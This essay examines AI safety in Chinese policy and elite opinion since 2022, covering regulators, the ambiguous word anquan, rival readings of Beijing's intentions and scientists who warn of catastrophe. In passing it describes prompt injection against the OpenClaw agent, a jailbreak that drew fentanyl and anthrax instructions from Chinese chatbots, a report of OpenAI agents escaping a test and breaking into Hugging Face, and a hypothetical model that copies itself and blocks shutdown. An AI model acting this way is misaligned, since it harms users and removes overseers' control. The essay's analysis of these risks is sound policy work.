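# AI safety in Chinese policy and elite opinion since 2022, and the Third Plenum clause on AI oversight

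## How Chinese AI policy is made, and what the word anquan means

China is the main rival of the United States in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 its scientists, regulators and leaders have spoken increasingly often about the technology's dangers. In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party held its Third Plenum, which set reform goals for the years to 2029. It adopted a resolution with a short clause calling for a system to oversee the *anquan* (安全) of AI. The official English version uses "safety", but the word can just as well mean "security", and observers abroad still disagree about what Chinese leaders have in mind. The leaders may fear, as some Western scientists do, that people could lose control of very capable machines, or they may be thinking of hackers and dissidents.

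A Party resolution, a regulator's risk list and a professor's speech all reach foreign readers as what "China" thinks, but they come from people with very different amounts of power.

### Who speaks

The Party ranks above the government. Xi Jinping heads both the Party, as general secretary, and the state, as president, and he sets the general policy line with the Politburo and its Standing Committee. Party commissions apply that line in particular fields. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the internet, and the Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates big research programmes.

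Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, found little sign that Xi decides everything in AI policy. State media had not credited him with directing the early AI rules, as they often do in other fields, and many provisions originated with academics and think tanks. In this account, Xi sets the direction, officials avoid contradicting his stated wishes, and people below him work out the details. The evidence for this dates from 2021 to 2023, however, and Xi has since engaged more directly with AI. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

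The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries under Premier Li Qiang. On 29 June 2026, a meeting he chaired called for "holding the bottom line on AI safety" and for better rules on testing and certification, according to Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026). Several ministries share responsibility for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, Science and Technology handles research, Public Security handles cybercrime, and Foreign Affairs handles international talks.

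The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, is the most important agency for binding rules. It drafts most of China's AI rules and started out controlling online content. Sources disagree on whom it answers to. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts it directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) puts it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission is its formal superior, but the confusion is understandable because Zhuang Rongwen, who took charge of the CAC in 2018, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department.

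The CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news feed, responded to concerns raised by the Party and later by the public. In 2017 state media criticized Toutiao, a news app whose automated feed weakened the Party's control over which stories people read. In 2020 a magazine article that built on work by Chinese sociologists caused a public outcry by describing how delivery apps pushed couriers into danger to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The CAC issued a draft in August 2021, and three other agencies co-signed the final version that December. It required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to respect couriers' rights to fair pay and adequate rest, requirements that Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces to these two episodes.

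Several expert bodies work alongside the regulators but have little power. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), a non-binding list of risks and countermeasures that reached its third version in September 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, analyses policy and tests AI models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing itself. The Asia Society analysts call the result an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to evaluate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) cannot order a company to change a model, and the agencies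 with that power lack the skill to evaluate it.

Professors, rather than business leaders, fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies on AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that Chinese business leaders have less appetite and less room to speak on AI policy than technology executives in the United States, who do much of the talking there. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the science ministry. Outside scientists also lecture the country's top leaders at Politburo study sessions. Gao Wen of Peking University led the 2018 session on AI, and Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference.

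It is less clear how far such access turns into policy. The courier provisions are decent evidence that scholars can shape details where the leadership has no settled position. But the newsletter Geopolitechs judged in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that much of the academic debate on AI governance had limited influence on policymaking. The history of the national AI law somewhat supports that view. The State Council announced plans for one in June 2023, two teams of scholars wrote model versions, and Sheehan thought an official draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024. No official draft appeared, and the legislative plans of 2025 showed no urgency to pass a law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

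### How much weight a text carries

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, has a rule for official comment: its authority depends on the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* applies the rule to the press. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the Central Committee, which owns the paper. An article signed by a scholar represents the scholar. The *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the same roof, has no real authority, though foreign reporters quote it constantly. Documents on AI sort in much the same way, from the highest rank down:

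| Kind of text | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee resolution | Third Plenum resolution, 2024 | What the leadership as a whole has put on the agenda | Which risks it has in mind, or what any company must do |
| Speech by Xi; official account of a Politburo or State Council meeting | Xi's 2018 remarks on AI | The direction officials should take | The content or date of a rule |
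| Law from the national legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Formal obligations and who enforces them | That every clause creates a duty |
| Rules from the CAC and ministries | 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms | What companies must do now, and which harms regulators police | Worries outside the issuing agency's remit |
| Standards and technical documents | 2025 standard on generative AI | How regulators expect companies to test | How strictly anyone checks |
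| Frameworks and ethical norms | The Framework | Which risks experts near the government take seriously | Which of those risks come first |
| Think-tank reports, signed articles, scholars' draft laws | CAICT reports | The range of permitted opinion, and ideas that may enter policy | The leadership's view |

All these kinds of text can appear at the same time. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a binding joint rule from the CAC and other agencies, along with two non-binding texts: a TC260 research report that proposes eight new standards for AI agents and a draft AI law by scholars.

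Plenum documents rank so high because these meetings set the strategic direction for the whole government. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng counted them among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. But a plenum resolution is not a law, and regulators can't apply it to a company until an agency writes a rule. In new industries, the central leadership often words its orders loosely so that ministries and provinces can experiment, so a vague clause is weak evidence of either indifference or a plan.

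A higher-ranking document can have less practical effect than a lower-ranking one. The Cybersecurity Law now has a clause on AI, but the clause adds no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 ranks far lower, yet it has shaped what developers do because the self-assessments that the CAC requires for public chatbots largely follow it.

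That same document also shows why drafts and final versions need comparing. In it TC260 advised developers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and misuse for biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard based on it, in May 2024, left those risks out. In September 2024 TC260 included many of them in the first version of the Framework, but the final standards of 2025 covered only present harms. The most likely explanation is that experts around the committee took the long-term risks seriously while the agencies with authority were not ready to make companies test for them. Even strict standards may be hard to enforce. In its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that regulators can enforce the tougher parts amid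 such fierce competition between Chinese developers.

Non-binding texts are still worth reading, partly because they can foreshadow later standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that only four months after the Framework's first version, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, soon took effect. The Framework does not rank its nearly thirty risks by priority, but other institutions set their own priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that people could lose control of advanced AI but ranks this a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the danger is unlikely in the near term.

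Statements by individual scientists are the hardest to weigh. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the blog Logogram, argues that savvy experts do not contradict the Party in public and that some repeat messages officials have given them, but that they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind. What they choose to say on those questions is therefore some indication of what they believe. The post also rejects the suspicion that scientists' warnings about AI are meant to impress foreigners, since most of those it examines are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The scientists could still be motivated by vanity or money. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China who often warns about unreliable systems, is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for them.

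### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for accidents and runaway systems and "AI security" for attacks. A Chinese official can write *anquan* without specifying which is meant, and a translator then has to choose. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper has "security" in its title, whereas CSET's version of the generative AI standard has "safety". Jeffrey Ding, who translated ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, uses both words with a slash, as Sheehan does where the meaning is unclear from context. Three cases show how much the meanings differ.

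Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside effective human oversight and nobody can readily correct or stop them. For example, a model might copy itself to another server and block attempts to shut it down. The resulting harm could be limited or catastrophic. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, and it includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Catastrophe could also result from misuse, for example if terrorists built a biological weapon with the help of a model that did as they asked. The Framework covers both loss of control and misuse under *anquan*. Its 2025 version recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and advises developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of training data.

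A hacked model is a more familiar kind of *anquan* problem. In March 2026 China's computer emergency response team warned users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own, about prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them and leaks private data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a guide to OpenClaw. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* translates the guide's title as "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The Chinese title begins with *anquan*, and the ministry was worried about the spread of misinformation.

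The third case, a chatbot that produces banned political content, is the most heavily regulated. Under the national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Breaches of "core socialist values", such as harm to national unity, come first on the list. TC260's 2024 document had a similar list. CSET's translators found that it included internationally familiar risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, alongside guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system.

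The China Media Project tested the results by asking three Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's care for ethnic traditions. Alibaba's named some and also praised the government. The test was small, with only three chatbots and a couple of questions, and it drew on sample questions from a supplement to the standard, not from the standard itself. But CSET's translators of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* also concluded from the text that the draft dealt partly with cybersecurity but mainly with content the Party finds objectionable.

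The issuer is therefore often the best clue to the meaning. In a CAC rule about public chatbots, *anquan* mostly concerns content, while in a warning from the emergency response team it concerns attacks. But regulators can apply a tool designed for one kind of *anquan* to another. Ng notes that the self-assessment now used for social stability and data protection could also cover help with biological weapons, if regulators became concerned about it.

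### The position before 2022

For years the leadership's formula was that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi used it in 2018, and officials repeated it. "Controllable" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who does the controlling. Sheehan reads the early uses as concerned with national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, and as having little to do with whether engineers could control how a system behaves. That fits the leadership's other concerns at the time. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, lists privacy and intellectual property among the short-term concerns, and unemployment, social stability and national security among the long-term ones. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* records that the slogan was still in use at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, so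 its presence in a later speech is weak evidence of what the speaker fears.

A concern closer to loss of control appeared in an official text in September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The fourth of its six basic requirements, on controllability and trustworthiness, gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction and to terminate an AI system's operation at any time. The requirement ends with the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

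In context, that sentence is more modest than it looks on its own, where it could be from a Western paper on runaway AI. When the committee described the public concerns it had considered, it named privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The rights to refuse and withdraw are consumer rights, though the right to shut a system down at any time goes further. The committee also asked its readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), notes that the document has no enforcement mechanism or penalties and that it came from one ministry's advisers, which makes it thin evidence for the views of the Party leadership.

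That same year, Gao Wen co-wrote a paper on the catastrophic risks of machines more intelligent than people. But China's first two binding AI regulations dealt with news feeds and deepfakes. Sheehan judges that extreme risks stayed on the margins of Chinese policy debate until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

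## Three readings of Beijing's statements on AI safety

Chinese warnings about advanced AI became common after ChatGPT, and foreign analysts interpret them in three ways. Some think the concern is real and growing. Others think the language mainly serves to protect the Party's hold on power, raise China's standing abroad and secure access to American chips. A third group thinks the concern is real but ranks below catching up with the United States. The answer matters to other governments because a leadership that fears a catastrophe would negotiate differently from one that wants chips.

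### The concern is real and growing

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made the best-known case for this reading in August 2024. His evidence was that research papers, public statements and government documents had all moved in the same direction within two years. They had also done so in a plausible order. A few prominent computer scientists began to discuss extreme risks around 2020, a leading Beijing lab held a full-day forum on the subject in June 2023, and stronger official statements followed. In October 2023 Xi repeated the 2021 ethical norms' requirement for human control, almost word for word, in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles for international rules.

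The argument is attractive because it does not depend on any single item. A scientist may want attention and a diplomat may want a seat at a summit, but those motives don't easily explain why so many different people changed their tone together. However, the items are less independent than they appear. Xue Lan, whose committee wrote the 2021 norms, also co-wrote a 2023 paper with Western scientists that warned of human extinction. If a few well-connected people produced much of the evidence, it is better evidence of their views than of the leadership's.

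Sheehan himself discounted evidence with another obvious explanation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a British summit in November 2023, but the declaration imposed no new duties, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would write the international rules without them. He gave more weight to the plenum clause, though he admitted that its meaning was unclear. He wrote that firmer evidence would be rules requiring developers to test for particular dangers, or a new institution like the British and American AI safety institutes.

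The China AI Safety and Development Association launched six months later. In a paper on the launch, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while relying more on AI for economic growth. But the association does no testing, and the Asia Society analysts still found no evaluator with clear authority in July 2026, so Sheehan's test is only partly met.

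Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, wrote a more combative version for *TIME*. Tse (2025) attacked an argument he constantly hears in American policy circles, that the United States needn't bother with AI safety because China doesn't. He called it flawed logic that excuses a reckless race. His company tracks Chinese safety work for foreign readers, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in that work's reputation.

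In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) now expects each government to reduce AI risks only where it thinks its own national security requires this, whatever the other does. Even if Chinese leaders did not care about humanity in general, they would only have to believe that a Chinese model could do serious harm to China.

### The language serves control, status and chips

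Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he predicted that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries, but he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States, whose lead he put at eight months. He thinks they use safety talks to seek access to American technology, especially the advanced chips that US export controls restrict. His main evidence is the only official dialogue of the Biden years, held in Geneva in 2024, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who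 complained about the controls.

McGuire's deeper argument comes from the history of arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline. The Americans and Soviets agreed on nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and Chinese leaders have never had such a fright. McGuire concludes that Beijing will accept limits on its own AI only if it falls so far behind that it would be worth doing so to get limits on American AI. He therefore wants tighter export controls alongside any talks.

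A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary describes the Geneva meeting similarly, so the account seems accurate, but it covers only one meeting. Former officials also differ on how the meeting came about. McGuire writes that Beijing had long sought such a dialogue. Julian Gewirtz, who also served on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Americans pushed for it and were at first rebuffed, partly because of Chinese anger over export controls. Beijing agreed once it saw little downside. If it had regarded the talks mainly as a route to chips, it should have needed less persuading.

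Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, summarized Beijing's priorities as "China first, not safety first". He was responding to an article in *Nature* that praised China's leadership in AI governance. In tests for the China Media Project in December 2025, a well-known trick for bypassing chatbot safeguards got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for producing fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, and it terminated the testers' accounts after a single attempt. Colville asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI lagged on something so basic. He found part of the answer in an expert commentary published with the Framework, which said the document would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

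The jailbreaks are good evidence of what regulators enforce, but they reveal little about what leaders believe, because even a worried government can fail to make companies fix safety problems. The commentary is more telling because it openly states the motive of selling AI abroad, though a government can have that motive and also want its AI to be safe.

Others read the statements as mainly about regime security. Lee (2026) takes this view in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that studies technological rivalry. Lee argues that Chinese officials weigh speed against control, whereas Americans weigh it against safety, and that by control the officials mostly mean the Party's command of information, data and social order. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he says that AI must remain under human control. Lee accepts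 that some people in China work on frontier risks, but thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

### The concern is real but ranks below catching up

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI. He also called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's outputs. China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, and some observers concluded that Beijing had rejected cooperation on safety outright.

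Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, disagreed on the Trivium China Podcast that October. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Amodei sees the American lead as a safeguard, but Beijing believes the measures that protect it harm China, and has begun to describe a ban on distillation as an unfair trading practice. Schaefer thinks the dismissive replies distract from how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning.

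She also explains why some safety measures would have drawbacks for China. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, now build on Chinese ones. China would lose the influence this gives it if it adopted stricter rules on release. Schaefer expects only a major security incident to change this calculation. Judging by China's conduct over COVID-19, she thinks officials would then close China off and not share what had happened.

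The simplest explanation for why people who believe in a danger would put it second is that they think it is far away, as Chan (2026) suggests in *China is scared of AI*. Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they expect AI to start rapidly improving itself much later than their American rivals do. Some engineers at leading Chinese labs say in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* that they trail the Americans by months or more and that the threat looks distant. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security.

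That plan is reasonable if only frontier models are dangerous, but it is a bad way to prevent misuse. A terrorist does not need the world's best model, and Chan notes that the leading Chinese models probably already pose many of the same risks as American ones.

### Where the readings are compatible

Sheehan and McGuire disagree less than they seem to. Both think binding agreements are out of reach for now, and both refuse to trade chips for safety. Sheehan would leave the talks if chips were all that Chinese officials wanted. He is also asking whether Beijing recognizes a danger, while McGuire is asking whether it would accept limits. A government can easily recognize a danger and still refuse the limits its rival proposes, which is more or less Schaefer's position.

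The analysts are also partly describing different people. Sheehan starts with scientists, Lee with the security apparatus, and Chan with companies and economic policymakers. They still disagree about whether the people with authority would make real sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk if they got nothing from abroad in return.

### What each reading predicts

Sheehan, McGuire and Schaefer each named some developments that would bear on their views. The other predictions in this table follow from the arguments.

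| | Real and growing concern | Control, status and chips | Real, but second to catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, and a body that can act on the results | Strict rules on content and data; catastrophic risks stay in non-binding texts | Rules on catastrophic risk come late, cost developers little speed and tighten after an accident |
| **Spending** | State money for research on loss of control and misuse grows steadily | Money goes to content control and to promoting Chinese standards abroad | Safety budgets grow but stay tiny beside those for chips and adoption |
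| **Company disclosure** | Regulators press developers to report dangerous capabilities | Companies report on content, and publish safety results where that helps sales | Labs borrow American methods and publish little while they are behind |
| **Conduct in talks** | Technical experts attend, and talks continue with chips off the table | Diplomats attend, and talks stall without concessions on chips | Serious work on shared threats, but no limits that would preserve the American lead |

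Some of these tests distinguish between the readings much better than others. All three readings are consistent with heavy regulation of chatbots' political content, so more of it would not favor any of them. A rule requiring developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons would be hard to reconcile with McGuire's or Lee's account.

Spending is an unreliable measure. Independent safety groups in China have almost no money despite the country's 539 billionaires, but ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* blames this mainly on charity rules that make independent organizations hard to fund. State funding is therefore a fairer test. Silence from companies is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek, as Lee notes, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

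The gap with the United States offers another way to test the three readings. McGuire expects Beijing to become more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind. The catch-up reading implies the opposite. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that the balance between control and growth has shifted in cycles since 2017, along with China's view of its own technological and economic position. If leaders put growth first when they feel behind, a narrower gap should leave more room for safety rules. If leaders are simply becoming more concerned about safety, rules should tighten as Chinese models become more capable, regardless of the gap.

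### Do statements to a home audience count for more?

A statement is good evidence of a belief if the speaker would probably not have made it without holding the belief. Statements to foreigners are often weak evidence. A diplomat who tells a summit that machines might escape human control looks responsible and gives up nothing, so he might say it whether or not his government was worried. The same words can be stronger evidence at home, where a leader who dwells on the dangers of AI may slow the adoption he is also demanding. Logogram's case for taking scientists' Chinese-language speeches seriously also rests on their audience.

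The argument is sound, but it doesn't always help those who think the concern is growing. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk in a magazine that the CAC manages. He is a senior official writing for Chinese readers, so the essay should count heavily. According to *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, his chief worry was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warned that AI was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Political security is his ministry's job, and a science minister might have ranked these risks differently.

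Statements aimed at domestic audiences can also be propaganda. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a commentary appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (钟, 2026) wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction, and blamed American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying little attention to safety. A Party outlet risks nothing by saying that an American model escaped control, so the commentary is much weaker evidence of sincere concern than the same warning about a Chinese model would have been.

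Statements to foreigners can also understate Chinese concern. After Amodei's essay, China's foreign-facing outlets sounded less alarmed than the debate at home, the opposite of what we would expect if Beijing exaggerated its worries for foreign audiences. The *China Daily* attacked the American view of AI as a winner-take-all contest. In the English edition of the *Global Times*, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found the wider Chinese technology and policy community sceptical of a slowdown but not flatly opposed. Many doubted Amodei's motives or the plan's feasibility, but in conversation some influential people expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing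 down.

Official outlets were responding to an essay that both attacked the Party and proposed a policy, and they mostly responded to the attack. Their hostility is therefore weak evidence of indifference to the danger. But if the people who made the private remarks were talking to Carnegie's researchers, they too were addressing foreigners, and their remarks should be discounted in the same way.

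The domestic text that best fits the growing-concern reading is a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. It also did not call for slower development, so heeding it would require Chinese companies to give up very little.

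## Chinese scientists and advisers who warn of catastrophe

The idea behind the *Qiushi* article had appeared in China five years earlier, in a paper by scientists with far better access to the leadership than most academics. In 2021 Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, both of Peking University, and five colleagues published "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Gao and his colleagues thought such a system might repeatedly improve its own design, with each improvement making it better at the next, until it far surpassed human thinking. Computer scientists call this loop recursive self-improvement and its runaway stage an intelligence explosion. Without sufficient countermeasures, the team wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".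 Researchers abroad had debated the same argument for years, so Sheehan says the paper was notable mainly because of Gao's influence.

The paper listed three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". It proposed studying how AI systems work, aligning them with human values and keeping them under control, and standardizing their architecture, training, data and security.

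The paper's details are muddled, as Logogram shows. The authors recommend basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because this would help it develop a consciousness like ours. Elsewhere they say that consciousness lets a machine escape control. They also call evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, a "feasible route" to giving machines human values. A paragraph later they say that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult and that only a complete digital emulation of the brain would do it. The paper is good evidence that its authors took the danger seriously in 2021, but they did not have much of a plan.

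Gao sounded calmer in July 2024, when he told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that AGI was a distant possibility. This doesn't contradict the paper, since someone can believe that AGI would be catastrophic by default and still expect it to take decades. But if Gao tells the officials he advises what he said in Shanghai, they are hearing that the danger is grave but not urgent, and a government that believed this might well put catching up first.

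### Access to power

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Policy scholars and a retired diplomat later joined them, and several of these people went on to build the China AI Safety and Development Association. The best-known advocates have different connections to power.

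| Person | Position | Connection to power |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Dean at Peking University and head of a major AI lab | Briefed the Politburo in 2018; sits on high-level science advisory bodies |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI; China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science | Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter; his students have founded leading AI start-ups |
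| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of a Beijing institute for AI safety | Member of the same expert committee as Xue; served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI |
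| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed lab; chairs a group that includes security agencies' experts |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Heads the board of a state-backed lab |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Former president of the internet company Baidu, with ties to industry |

Briefing the Politburo is the most prestigious of these connections, but a regular place among the people who test AI and write its standards may be more useful. Zhou has one through his group, whose vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according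 to Concordia AI.

At least one of Zhou's ideas has also reached economic planners. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. A year later Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the state planning agency, cited it at WAIC as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. His praise does not commit the agency to any action.

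Yao's access seems to rest more on his prestige. In July 2025 he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google to warn about AI, met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, Chen promised to coordinate development with safety. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches that week, but the account lists no specific risks.

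### Disagreements over timing, mechanism and remedy

Yao is the most outspoken of the group. He began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020 and spoke about it more urgently in 2023. At the conference where Gao called AGI distant, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He and Zhou argued there that research should urgently shift towards safety.

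Huang's forecasts are closer to Gao's. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain" from surpassing the human brain, and he has predicted AGI for around 2045 ever since. In 2024 he expected that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster.

Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, seems to expect trouble sooner. At WAIC that July he said that AI already showed some ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could develop beyond what people can predict or control. He added that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI gain only a temporary advantage and weaken human oversight. He had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before and gave them a single slide, which is too little to call him a campaigner. But the scientists who briefed the Politburo in 2018 and 2025 have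 since given noticeably different impressions of how soon trouble might come.

They also differ on how a catastrophe would happen. Gao's paper and Zheng's slide both start from a machine that improves itself, while Yao thinks malicious people could just as well cause the destruction. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at WAIC 2025 that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Huang worries about slow damage as well as sudden disasters. He contrasts the first atomic bomb, which alarmed everyone at once, with pollution from chemical fertilizers, which is hard to measure but can do a lot of harm, and he likens the flood of low-quality AI text to the pollution.

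Zhang Bo, a veteran computer scientist who also works for an AI security company, said in a 2022 speech that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when these approached human intelligence, but had instead lost it "while machines’ intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard it is to control neural networks, and about harms such as deepfake fraud. At that time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He has also warned of catastrophe if machines develop a "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means long-term goals and the ability to plan for them.

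The deepest disagreement is over whether the remedy is technical or political. Zhou's answer is mostly technical. He and his colleagues have sorted safety methods into three layers. The lowest layer trains a model to behave acceptably, the middle one provides ways to inspect the model and intervene in its workings, and the highest lets the model examine its own actions and values. Logogram points out that some of these methods are still only research goals. One is scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and nobody has a mature way of doing that.

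Huang has moved towards technical remedies. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. In 2025 he told an interviewer that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He wants spending on risks to match the enthusiasm for development, but doubts that it will.

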